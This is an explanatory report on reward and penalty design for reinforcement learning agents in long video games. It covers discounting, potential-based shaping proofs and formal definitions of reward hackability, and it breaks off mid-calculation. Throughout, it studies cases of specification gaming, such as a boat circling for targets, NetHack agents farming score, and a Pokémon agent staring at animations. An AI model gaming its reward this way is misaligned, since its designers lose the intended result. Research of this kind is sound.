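# Reward and Penalty Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Long Video Games, and the Unintended Behaviour It Produces

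## How game-playing agents are trained and why designers add rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used this method to build agents for video games, including games that take a person many hours to finish. In these long games, the event that matters, usually winning, comes so late and so rarely that an agent can learn little from it alone. Designers therefore add rewards for other things, such as collecting gold or visiting new places. These added rewards often work, but sometimes the agent collects them instead of pursuing the game's main goal.

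### The training loop and the return

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the loop of observation, action and reward, using a Game Boy game from 1996. The agent receives a shrunken copy of the screen and a few numbers from the game, such as the health of its creatures, and picks one of seven buttons. The emulator holds the button for 8 frames, releases it for 16, and returns a new screen and a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, which here is a neural network. One run of the game from start to reset is called an episode.

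Thirty-two copies of the game ran in parallel. After each had played 2,048 steps, the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, used all 65,536 steps to adjust the network. The algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with what the network had predicted. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable and the others less probable, within a limit on how far one update can change the policy. This procedure uses no information about the purpose of the game, so the designer's goals can shape the policy only through the reward.

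The quantity that training maximises is the return, the sum of rewards with later ones weighted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it two jobs: it keeps the sum finite when play could go on for ever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, so the weight falls to one half when γᵏ = ½, which gives a half-life of

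k = ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps.

Small changes in γ have a large effect. While training OpenAI Five, its agent for the team game Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. Each decision covers 0.133 seconds of play, so the formula gives half-lives of 346 steps (46 seconds) and about 2,310 steps (five minutes), which match the figures OpenAI published. The Pokémon agent used 0.997, which gives a half-life of 231 steps. Some authors instead quote the "effective horizon", 1/(1 − γ), which measures the same thing but gives a larger number, 333 steps for the Pokémon agent.

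Discounting can lead an agent to favour a quick reward over a choice that would help it later. When Pleines and colleagues let their agent choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, the first important opponent. Choosing any Pokémon earned an immediate reward, and Squirtle lay one action further away. Beating Brock took more than 3,000 steps, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward that distant keeps about one eight-thousandth of its weight. Squirtle's advantage against Brock therefore added almost nothing to the return the agent was maximising.

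Control engineers assign a cost c to each step and minimise the total, instead of maximising total reward. Setting r = −c turns one problem into the other, as the paired formulas in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) show. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves that the best policies are the same for any total that is linear in the stepwise costs. In writing about games, "costs" usually means penalties, which are negative terms in an otherwise positive reward, such as a deduction for each step or death.

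### Why the final outcome is hard to learn from

Six games supply most of the evidence on reward design in long games.

- **Pokémon Red** is a role-playing game in which the player explores a grid of towns and caves, trains creatures for turn-based battles, and must beat eight gym leaders and then a Champion.
- **Dota 2** sets two teams of five heroes against each other in real time. A match ends when one team destroys the main building, the "ancient", in the other's base.
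- **StarCraft II** is a real-time strategy game. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies, with most of the enemy's activity hidden from view.
- **NetHack**, first released in 1987, sends a lone adventurer through a randomly generated dungeon to fetch an amulet and escape with it, a feat known as ascension.
- **Minecraft** is an open world of blocks to dig up and craft into tools and buildings. Researchers mostly set the goals themselves.
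- **Factorio** is about automation: the player links drills, furnaces and assembling machines into factories of growing size.

These games are long by the standards of earlier research. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Dota 2 match takes about 45 minutes and about 20,000 decisions, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. *The Environment*, a page documenting a project to train an agent for the whole of Pokémon Red, estimates that the average person needs 25 hours to finish the game for the first time. Skilled players in the study by Pleines and colleagues used about 16,800 steps on roughly the first fifth of the game. A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024), a set of game-based tests for language models.

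If the designer rewards only final success, the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random and will not become Pokémon Champion that way. Every episode then returns zero, so the algorithm has no basis for distinguishing better play from worse. NetHack has the same problem. A program can easily detect ascension, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is too rare to give any usable signal on its own.

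In Dota 2, by contrast, training does produce wins to reward, because the agent plays against copies of itself and one side wins each completed match. It is hard to work out which of 20,000 decisions led to the win, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Discounting makes this harder, because even at γ = 0.9997, a win at the end of a full match has only about 0.25% of its weight when valued from the first move.

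Agents can still learn from sparse reward. OpenAI trained an agent for one-against-one Dota 2 only on wins and losses, and it reached the level of semi-professional players. But it learned about ten times more slowly than the version with added rewards and ended up weaker. When a project already needs months of computing, a tenfold slowdown is enough reason to add rewards.

### The kinds of reward a designer can add

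Shaping reward is extra reward meant to guide learning towards the real goal. Designers use a few kinds of it, and two of the agents already introduced provide examples of every kind between them.

| Kind of term | Pokémon Red agent | Dota 2 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | none | 5 for a win |
| Progress counter | 2 for each completed event | 2.25 to 6 for each major enemy building |
| Stock measure | 0.5 per creature level, tapering off; 2.5 times the fraction of health regained | 0.006 per unit of gold gained; 0.002 per experience point |
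| Exploration bonus | 0.005 for each new map position | none |
| Penalty | none | −1 for a hero's death; −0.15 per second outside the assigned part of the map |

The reward for the final outcome is the one closest to what the designer wants, and the main decision is how large to make it relative to the other rewards. In Dota 2, destroying one enemy barracks was nominally worth 6, more than winning the game. These values overstate the barracks' relative worth, because Berner and colleagues shrank every reward except the win by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of play.

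A progress counter is a number read from the game that tracks how far the player has come, such as quests completed, badges won or towers destroyed. Rewarding increases in this number guides the agent towards the ending. The agent normally earns each reward only once, because a quest stays completed. Designers must still decide which events count and whether they all earn the same reward. The Pokémon agent earned the same 2 points for an optional errand as for a battle that the story requires.

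Designers use stock measures to reward an agent for the amount of something the player holds or produces, such as gold, creature levels or factory output. The aim is to build up strength that will be useful later. Levels can be measured as a stock, using the total the party now holds, or as a count of levels gained. The way the designer rewards a stock affects how much reward the agent can get from it, for example when a hero's health drops from 100 to 40 and then recovers.

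- If the reward is the change in health, the loss of 60 and the gain of 60 cancel, apart from a small effect of discounting. Going round the loop again earns nothing.
- If only increases pay, each round earns 60, and the agent can repeat it for as long as the game supplies injuries.
- If the reward is the total at every step, the agent earns by holding a high stock and prolonging the episode, whether or not it does anything with what it has.

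All these schemes appear in plausible designs. The healing term in the Pokémon agent rewards only increases, as does the gold term in Dota 2, where a hero keeps the reward after spending the gold. In the usual NetHack task, the reward is the change in the game's score from one step to the next, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes. A theorem on potential-based shaping makes the idea of rewarding changes precise and gives a form of added reward that does not change the best policy.

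Caps also matter for rewards based on accumulated quantities such as gold and levels, which can keep growing long after they have stopped helping. Pleines and colleagues gave 0.5 points per level up to a party total of 22, about the total needed for the second gym leader, and 0.125 points for each level beyond that. A party with 30 levels in total therefore earned 12 points instead of 15. This reduced the reward for extra levels but did not cap it.

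An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching places or situations it has not met before, regardless of what they contain. Pleines and colleagues added one because an agent without it settled into a policy of hardly leaving its home town. The designer must define what counts as new (a map position, a screen image, a rare combination of situation and action) and how long visited places stay on record. Pleines and colleagues rewarded each position once per episode. *The Environment* describes a project that instead cleared the record at intervals during a single long game, so the agent could be rewarded for the same places again. This helps somewhat in a game whose story sends the player back to earlier towns.

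Penalties discourage failure and waste. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) describe this kind of waste in Pokémon agents that repeat the same few actions, open and close menus, or wander about. Designers can penalise an event, such as a death, or every step that passes. A per-step penalty encourages speed, but if the agent can end the episode itself, for instance by dying, it also discourages staying alive. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the penalty relative to the positive rewards.

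Designers can attach a penalty to behaviour they want, because the agent's incentive is the sum of all the rewards and penalties an event triggers. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, but the kill also earned it rewards for gold and experience. Those rewards were so large that Berner and colleagues used the penalty to offset part of them.

### Proxy rewards and specification gaming

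Every term in the table except the win is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective, which is what the designer wants the agent to do.

In NetHack, scoring well and winning can be very different. The in-game score rises with the depth reached, enemies killed and gold collected. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the version of the game that most researchers use, recommends the score as a sensible proxy for gradual progress, but notes that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels of the dungeon, killing monsters there, and made no attempt at the amulet.

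This behaviour is called specification gaming, or reward hacking in many sources. By definition, the agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective. In the best-known example, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon hitting targets and never finished the race. The high proxy reward distinguishes specification gaming from a failure to learn, in which the agent both scores and plays badly. A better algorithm might fix a failure to learn but may well make specification gaming worse.

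Skalse and colleagues defined the idea mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). As *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarizes the definition, a proxy is "unhackable" relative to the true reward if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This standard is demanding because a proxy fails it if the two rewards rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find either policy. A hackable proxy is therefore a risk, and experiments are needed to determine whether an agent exploits it.

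In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that each extra shaping component gives the policy something else to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to game. Their argument is about language models, but it applies fairly well to games. The designer of a long game therefore faces a trade-off, because an agent learns most slowly, if at all, from the reward that is hardest to game.

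Detecting the problem requires a measure separate from the reward, because the reward can rise whether the agent is playing well or farming. The NetHack agents in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* train on score, but the paper also reports *BALROG*'s progress measure, which estimates how likely a human player who had got that far would be to win.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

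Much of what people know about specification gaming comes from case reports, in which a researcher describes one agent that did something unexpected. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 of these from across machine learning, 16 of them new and first-hand. A good report shows that a behaviour can happen and often explains the mechanism. It doesn't show how often the behaviour happens, because researchers don't write up agents that do roughly what their designers intended.

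Ablations are experiments that remove or change one component and compare the result with the unchanged system, so they can tie a behaviour to a particular reward term. In long games they are slow and their results are noisy. Pleines and colleagues repeated each of theirs five times, with a typical training run lasting about 36 hours, and still found large differences between runs of the same design. Small artificial environments avoid the long training times. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a gap between proxy and true reward into its environment so that it can be measured exactly, but the task is much simpler than any of these games.

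Large engineering projects can give strong evidence that a hand-made proxy reward is good enough, but weak evidence about which of its terms were needed. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 with a reward that Berner and colleagues wrote at the outset from their knowledge of the game and later changed only slightly. The team lacked the resources to test most of its choices separately. Mathematical results hold for every game that meets their assumptions, but they usually concern the best possible policy, which no one has trained for any of the six games in this report.

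## When an added reward changes the best way to play

An added reward can change which policy earns the highest return. Researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s, in tasks far simpler than a long video game. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of reward shaping avoids it.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards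 the goal and lost none on the rest.

The soccer case comes from the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate rapidly, because each renewed contact counted as another touch.

In both cases, the agent gained reward for entering a good situation and lost none for leaving it, as with a health reward that counts only increases. Klassen gives a simple numerical version of the bicycle problem. Every step subtracts 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat the pair until it has earned more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If each step back also loses 3, the pair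 loses 2 overall and the agent has no reason to make it.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised that correction. The designer gives every state s, meaning the complete situation of the game at one moment, a number Φ(s) called its potential. Higher potentials should mark more promising states. When action a takes the game from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

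The agent gains the slightly discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it, for any choice of potential function Φ.

To prove this, add F to the ordinary reward at each of n steps and discount as usual. The shaping terms alone come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

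Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with each sign, and cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If G is the original return and G′ the return with shaping, then

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ).

If play never ends and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. The term Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

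The whole ranking of policies stays the same, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. The cancellation also happens separately in every run of play, whatever the agent can see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as most agents that play from a screen do.

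Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind certain to be safe if the designer assumes nothing about the rules of the game or its original reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) gives a version of the proof, which shows how to construct a game where any given alternative fails. Suppose the shaping reward F is not potential-based. Then we can set up two routes to the same place whose total shaping rewards differ by some amount Δ. Let the true reward favour the route with less shaping by Δ/2. An agent that receives both rewards then gets Δ/2 more from the worse route.

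So a shaping reward of any other form changes the best policy in some game, though not necessarily the one at hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer has to know a good deal about the task to use these additional changes, and that knowledge is hard to get in a game as large as NetHack. OpenAI's Dota 2 team acknowledged that these guarantees did not apply to the reward it used.

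### A boat race with invented numbers

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the CoastRunners boat's circling to shaping that was not potential-based, in which the rewards for hitting targets along the track changed the best policy. A simplified race with invented numbers shows how.

The original reward is 1,000 points for finishing the course, which ends the episode. The designer adds points for hitting targets, and the targets reappear. The boat starts in a lagoon, where a 20-step lap hits targets worth 30 points. The course takes 800 steps and passes targets worth 100 points, so finishing earns 1,100 points in all. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and there is no discounting.

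- Looping to the end takes 1,000 / 20 = 50 laps and pays 50 × 30 = 1,500.
- Finishing at once pays 1,100.
- Looping for the 200 spare steps and then finishing pays 10 × 30 + 1,100 = 1,400.

The best policy never finishes the race. Under the original reward, finishing would have won by 1,000 to 0.

The target points can be replaced with a potential that starts at 0, rises along the course to 100 just before the finish line, and returns to 0 when the episode ends. A boat circling in the lagoon gains 5 points of potential on the way out and loses them on the way back, so 50 laps add up to 0. A boat that finishes gains 100 points along the course, loses them on the last step, and keeps the 1,000 for finishing. The totals match those of the original reward, but the boat now receives some reward for progress long before it crosses the line.

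The designer could try to repair the target points in other ways, but the result would depend on details of the course. If the race took only 600 steps, the best policy would be to circle for 400 steps, earn 600 points, and then finish for a total of 1,700. With a prize above 1,100 for finishing the 800-step course, the boat would also finish, but only after circling for the 200 spare steps.

Discounting limits what an agent can earn from an endless loop, but the total may still be comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work through an example in a small grid world with γ = 0.99 and a bonus that rewards progress but does not penalise retreat. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Under potential-based shaping, a loop of L steps from state s adds only (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is close to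 zero.

### Where the guarantee stops

The potential in the boat race had to fall to zero at the end because of the term γⁿΦ(sₙ). In an episode that stops, this term does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent earns more by choosing the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1). Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time.

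This solution has a side effect when potentials are negative, as they are when the designer uses minus the distance to the goal. Ending the episode, even by dying, then raises the potential to zero and gives the agent a bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a nine-by-nine grid where the agent must cross a line of lava through a single gap. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway along the path gives about 0.5, while the best safe step gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so death is never the best choice. But a new agent learns from the rewards of individual steps, and this potential more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

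The theorem also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the game. This matters a great deal in long games, where training ends well before the agent reaches the best policy.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why learning speed can vary so much. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action, called a Q-value. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values and leaving the reward unchanged. The effect of shaping therefore depends on the Q-values the algorithm would otherwise have started with. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving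 the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a 25-by-25 grid. They used the true value of each square as the potential, which should be ideal guidance. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

Müller and Kudenko also describe a difficulty that grows with the length of a game. If a step raises the potential Φ(s) by only a small amount δ, the shaping reward is γδ − (1 − γ)Φ(s), which is negative once Φ(s) is large enough. For example, if the potential climbs evenly from 0 to 100 over 10,000 steps, each step adds 0.01. With the Pokémon agent's discount factor γ of 0.997, every step of steady progress earns a negative shaping reward once the potential passes about 3.3. Standing still earns a slightly lower reward, so the agent still has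 a reason to move on, but the difference is small compared with the penalty common to both.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several forms of shaping, with ten runs of each condition and the same learning algorithm that trained the Pokémon agent. On the lava grid, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with no shaping. The straight-line potential, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear benefit. In 20 runs with a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreat, no agent learned the task, so the looping problem occurred in practice. But on a similar grid with walls instead of lava, some agents that used the shortest-path potential and saw only a five-by-five area got stuck in loops and never learned. These grids are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures would occur in a game like Minecraft.

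Finally, the theorem means that potential-based shaping preserves the best way to play under the original reward, even if that reward is badly designed. In a Lego task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead. Adding potential-based shaping to that reward would leave flipping the block as attractive as before. Similarly, an agent trained on NetHack's score would still earn the most reward by scoring points, even if winning required something else.

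### Why almost every proxy can be gamed

Most rewards in long games are not potential-based additions to the true objective, so they do not preserve the full ranking of policies. A designer might settle for less and ask only that the proxy never prefer one policy while the true reward prefers the other. Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of policy π and J₂(π) for its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

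J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Ties are harmless under this definition. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination with a higher proxy reward is worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values those two more. A proxy that rewards every room equally can also fail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, cleaning the first two scores higher than cleaning the third, although the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

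The robot has just eight possible policies, but a neural network usually assigns each action a probability that can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same return and so provides no guidance. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it keeps the ranking identical, whereas a reward for badges or gold generally changes it.

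The proof relies on expected return being linear. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with these counts as coordinates. A reward defines a direction in that space, and points further along it have higher expected return. If the policies fill a region with some volume, however small, any two rewards with different directions will rank some pair of points in it differently. This remains true when considering only policies close to the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

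Restricting the designer to a finite list of policies can make it possible to find an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually rotating the direction of the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, requiring that the visit counts of the listed policies not all lie on one straight line. A list of only two policies fails this condition, because two points always lie on a line. If the two have different true returns, a second reward that keeps their order is equivalent to the true reward, and one that reverses it is hackable. The only other possibility is a tie, which leaves nothing to optimise.

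The finite case is of little practical help for a long game. The theorem shows that an unhackable proxy exists, but not that it would be easy to learn from, and agents that sample their actions from probabilities are not limited to a finite set of policies anyway. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, if they rely on optimising a reward at all.

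The impossibility result is less alarming than it may seem, because it rests on a definition that Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. The definition counts a reversed pair even if the two policies differ by a trivial amount. It also gives equal weight to cases where the proxy undervalues an excellent policy, though an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy.

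*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition of hackability by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what a game designer wants to know, which is whether optimising the proxy would make the agent play worse than some acceptable standard.

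### Bonuses that depend on what the agent has already seen

The 1999 theorem does not cover exploration bonuses, because its potential depends only on the state of the game, while whether a map position is new depends on where the agent has been. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also notes that the guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas novelty fades during training. Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that can depend on the agent's whole training history, and tested bonuses converted to this form in small grid worlds. Their method cancels the accumulated bonus at the end of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that this treats knowledge as worthless once the episode ends.

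Their own approach treats learning itself as the game. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, the state consists of the current situation and everything the agent has observed so far. The agent begins with beliefs about which game it might be in and revises them as it plays. A learning algorithm is a policy for this larger game because it maps a situation and a history to an action. The best algorithm explores exactly as much as is worthwhile given the agent's initial beliefs.

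Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in this larger game into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an ideal learner that had observed nothing yet. The value of information is the extra return the learner can expect from what it has observed. An added reward, which they call a pseudo-reward, helps when it corrects for the algorithm underestimating or overestimating either value. A bonus for approaching a goal signals opportunity, and a bonus for visiting new places signals information. A bonus misleads the agent when it tracks the real value poorly. For example, an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image may stare at a television showing random channels, because its predictions keep failing even though it learns nothing useful.

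To prevent such behaviour from becoming optimal, they define a potential Φ(h) over the history h and pay

F(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁).

For example, Φ could count the different places visited so far. The telescoping argument still holds, and Lidayan and colleagues prove that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best learning algorithm stays the best. The result applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm.

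They also give a bound for algorithms that look only k steps ahead. Suppose no reward exceeds Rmax in size and no potential exceeds Φmax. An algorithm that maximises the shaped return over k steps then loses, compared with the best algorithm, at most

2γᵏ(Φmax + Rmax · γ/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.997, Rmax = 1 and Φmax = 100, looking 231 steps ahead gives a bound of about 432, which is very loose because no policy can earn more than about 333. At 2,310 steps the bound falls below 1. Shaping contributes 2γᵏΦmax, which is less than a quarter of the bound in this example. The rest comes from ignoring real rewards beyond the horizon.

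Most game projects train a policy, not a learning algorithm, and Lidayan and colleagues prove a different result for that case. If the potential never falls during training and never exceeds some limit, then for any tolerance ε there is a point in training after which every policy that maximises the shaped return comes within ε of the best true return. This is because a policy can gain from the shaping within an episode only by raising the potential. Since the potential never falls and has a limit, it can rise by ε or more only a limited number of times, so the possible gain is eventually smaller than ε. The theorem gives no bound on when this happens, and in a large game it might not happen before training ends.

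The proof assumes episodes of equal length. Once the potential stops rising, shaping subtracts (1 − γ)Φ from the reward at each step, and an agent that could end the episode early would avoid some of these deductions. Lidayan and colleagues therefore apply all the remaining shaping rewards at once when an episode ends early.

They tested the idea in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. A plain bonus for distance from the valley floor helped at first, but the agent eventually avoided the goal to keep collecting it. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but did not help the agent learn, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back. A third version used the greatest distance reached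 so far in training as the potential. That distance does not fall when the car rolls back, and over ten runs the agents learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

The map bonus of the Pokémon Red agent does not meet the conditions of this theorem. Pleines and colleagues rewarded each position once per episode and then reset the count, so the agent could earn the same bonus again in every episode. A count that met the conditions would continue throughout training and reward each position only once. But the agent might then enter a cave by chance, collect the reward and never learn the way back. Lidayan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in Mountain Car, where the car sometimes set a new record by chance before it could repeat it. They smoothed the record so that it rose gradually.

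## Reports of single agents that scored well without playing as intended

### The boat in CoastRunners

OpenAI trained the CoastRunners boat while testing Universe, its software for training and measuring agents on games. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the team had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The goal was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The reward was the game's own score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The team assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race.

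The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The post does not give the scores themselves or the number of players, so the figure shows that circling scored higher than ordinary play but not how reliably.

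OpenAI did not add the points for targets in CoastRunners, although Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward. It used the game's own score, which Dharna and colleagues say was standard practice in research on game-playing agents. A designer who adds no rewards can therefore still end up training an agent on a proxy. The makers of CoastRunners designed its score for people, who know without being told that they are supposed to finish the race.

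OpenAI did not report changing the reward and retraining the boat. Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies: imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's episodes, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. They thought even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. Dharna and colleagues think a different layout of targets, or a course with no lagoon, would probably have stopped it too. That is plausible, because the best policy in the invented race depended heavily on the details of the course, but neither account describes testing such a change.

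### New screens in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden, a software engineer in Seattle, changed the reward several times during one project. He presented the results in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and later co-authored the Pokémon Red study by Pleines and colleagues. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, each game covered two hours of play, which a sped-up emulator finished in about six minutes, and 40 games ran at once. At that speed, the project's 50,000 hours of play take about 63 hours, not counting the time to update the network. Whidden therefore had time to watch what the agent did, change the reward and train again.

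The agent was meant to explore the game and make progress in it, and beating Brock, the first gym leader, became the natural end point. Whidden's first reward was an exploration bonus for new screens. In an account he gave to Dharna and colleagues, he explains that the program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with the most similar ones at each step. If none came within a set distance, the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the collection.

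At first the bonus worked, and the agent soon learned to leave the room where the game begins. Once outdoors, it stayed in one part of the starting town, near animated water and flowers and a few walking characters. Collecting new images there was much easier than walking to the next town. A single repeating animation would soon have run out of new images, but several moving things can combine in many ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water has eight frames, the flowers have four, and two characters can each stand in 20 places. A player who never moves could then see 8 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 different screens.

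Whidden raised the threshold for how much a screen had to differ from the stored ones to count as new. The animations changed too little of the picture to meet it, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The behaviour stopped after this one change, which is fairly good evidence that he had found the cause.

A higher threshold may have weakened the incentive to explore caves. Moving a short way through a cave changes the screen less than walking from a town into a forest, so a bonus for very different screens gives little reward underground. Whidden's agent went deep into Mt. Moon, the cave between the first and second gyms, but never found the way out. GamesRadar attributes this to the sameness of the cave's passages. Whidden later released a second version of the code under the name PWhiddy, in *PokemonRedExperiments*. It rewards new map coordinates instead of new screens, and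 its agent reaches Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave. Whether a coordinate is new doesn't depend on how the screen looks, so the new bonus would help with both the flowers and the cave. However, the second version also contains other changes, and no published run separates their effects.

### Party levels and the Pokémon Center

The agent was rewarded only for reaching new screens, so it had no reason to fight or catch Pokémon, and it ran from every battle. Whidden therefore added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in the party, the group of up to six that the player carries. The agent then began to fight and catch Pokémon.

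The agent then went into a Pokémon Center, where players can heal their party for free and store Pokémon on a computer. By pressing buttons more or less at random, it deposited some of its own Pokémon, which sharply lowered the party's total level. From then on, the agent avoided Pokémon Centers and so stopped healing there. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden's explanation that a single such loss was enough to give the agent "a negative association" with the entire building.

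The explanation depends on how the program calculated reward from levels. Whidden called the deposit "a single event with an extreme reward value", which suggests that the reward was the change in total level since the previous step. If the reward had been the total itself at every step, the deposit would have lowered every later reward by the same amount instead of causing one large loss.

Assuming that the reward was the change, take an invented party with Pokémon at levels 12, 8 and 5, a total of 25. Depositing the two weaker ones leaves 12, so the agent loses 13 points. Potential-based shaping with total level as the potential would have produced nearly the same loss. With γ = 0.997, the reward for the deposit is

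0.997 × 12 − 25 ≈ −13.04,

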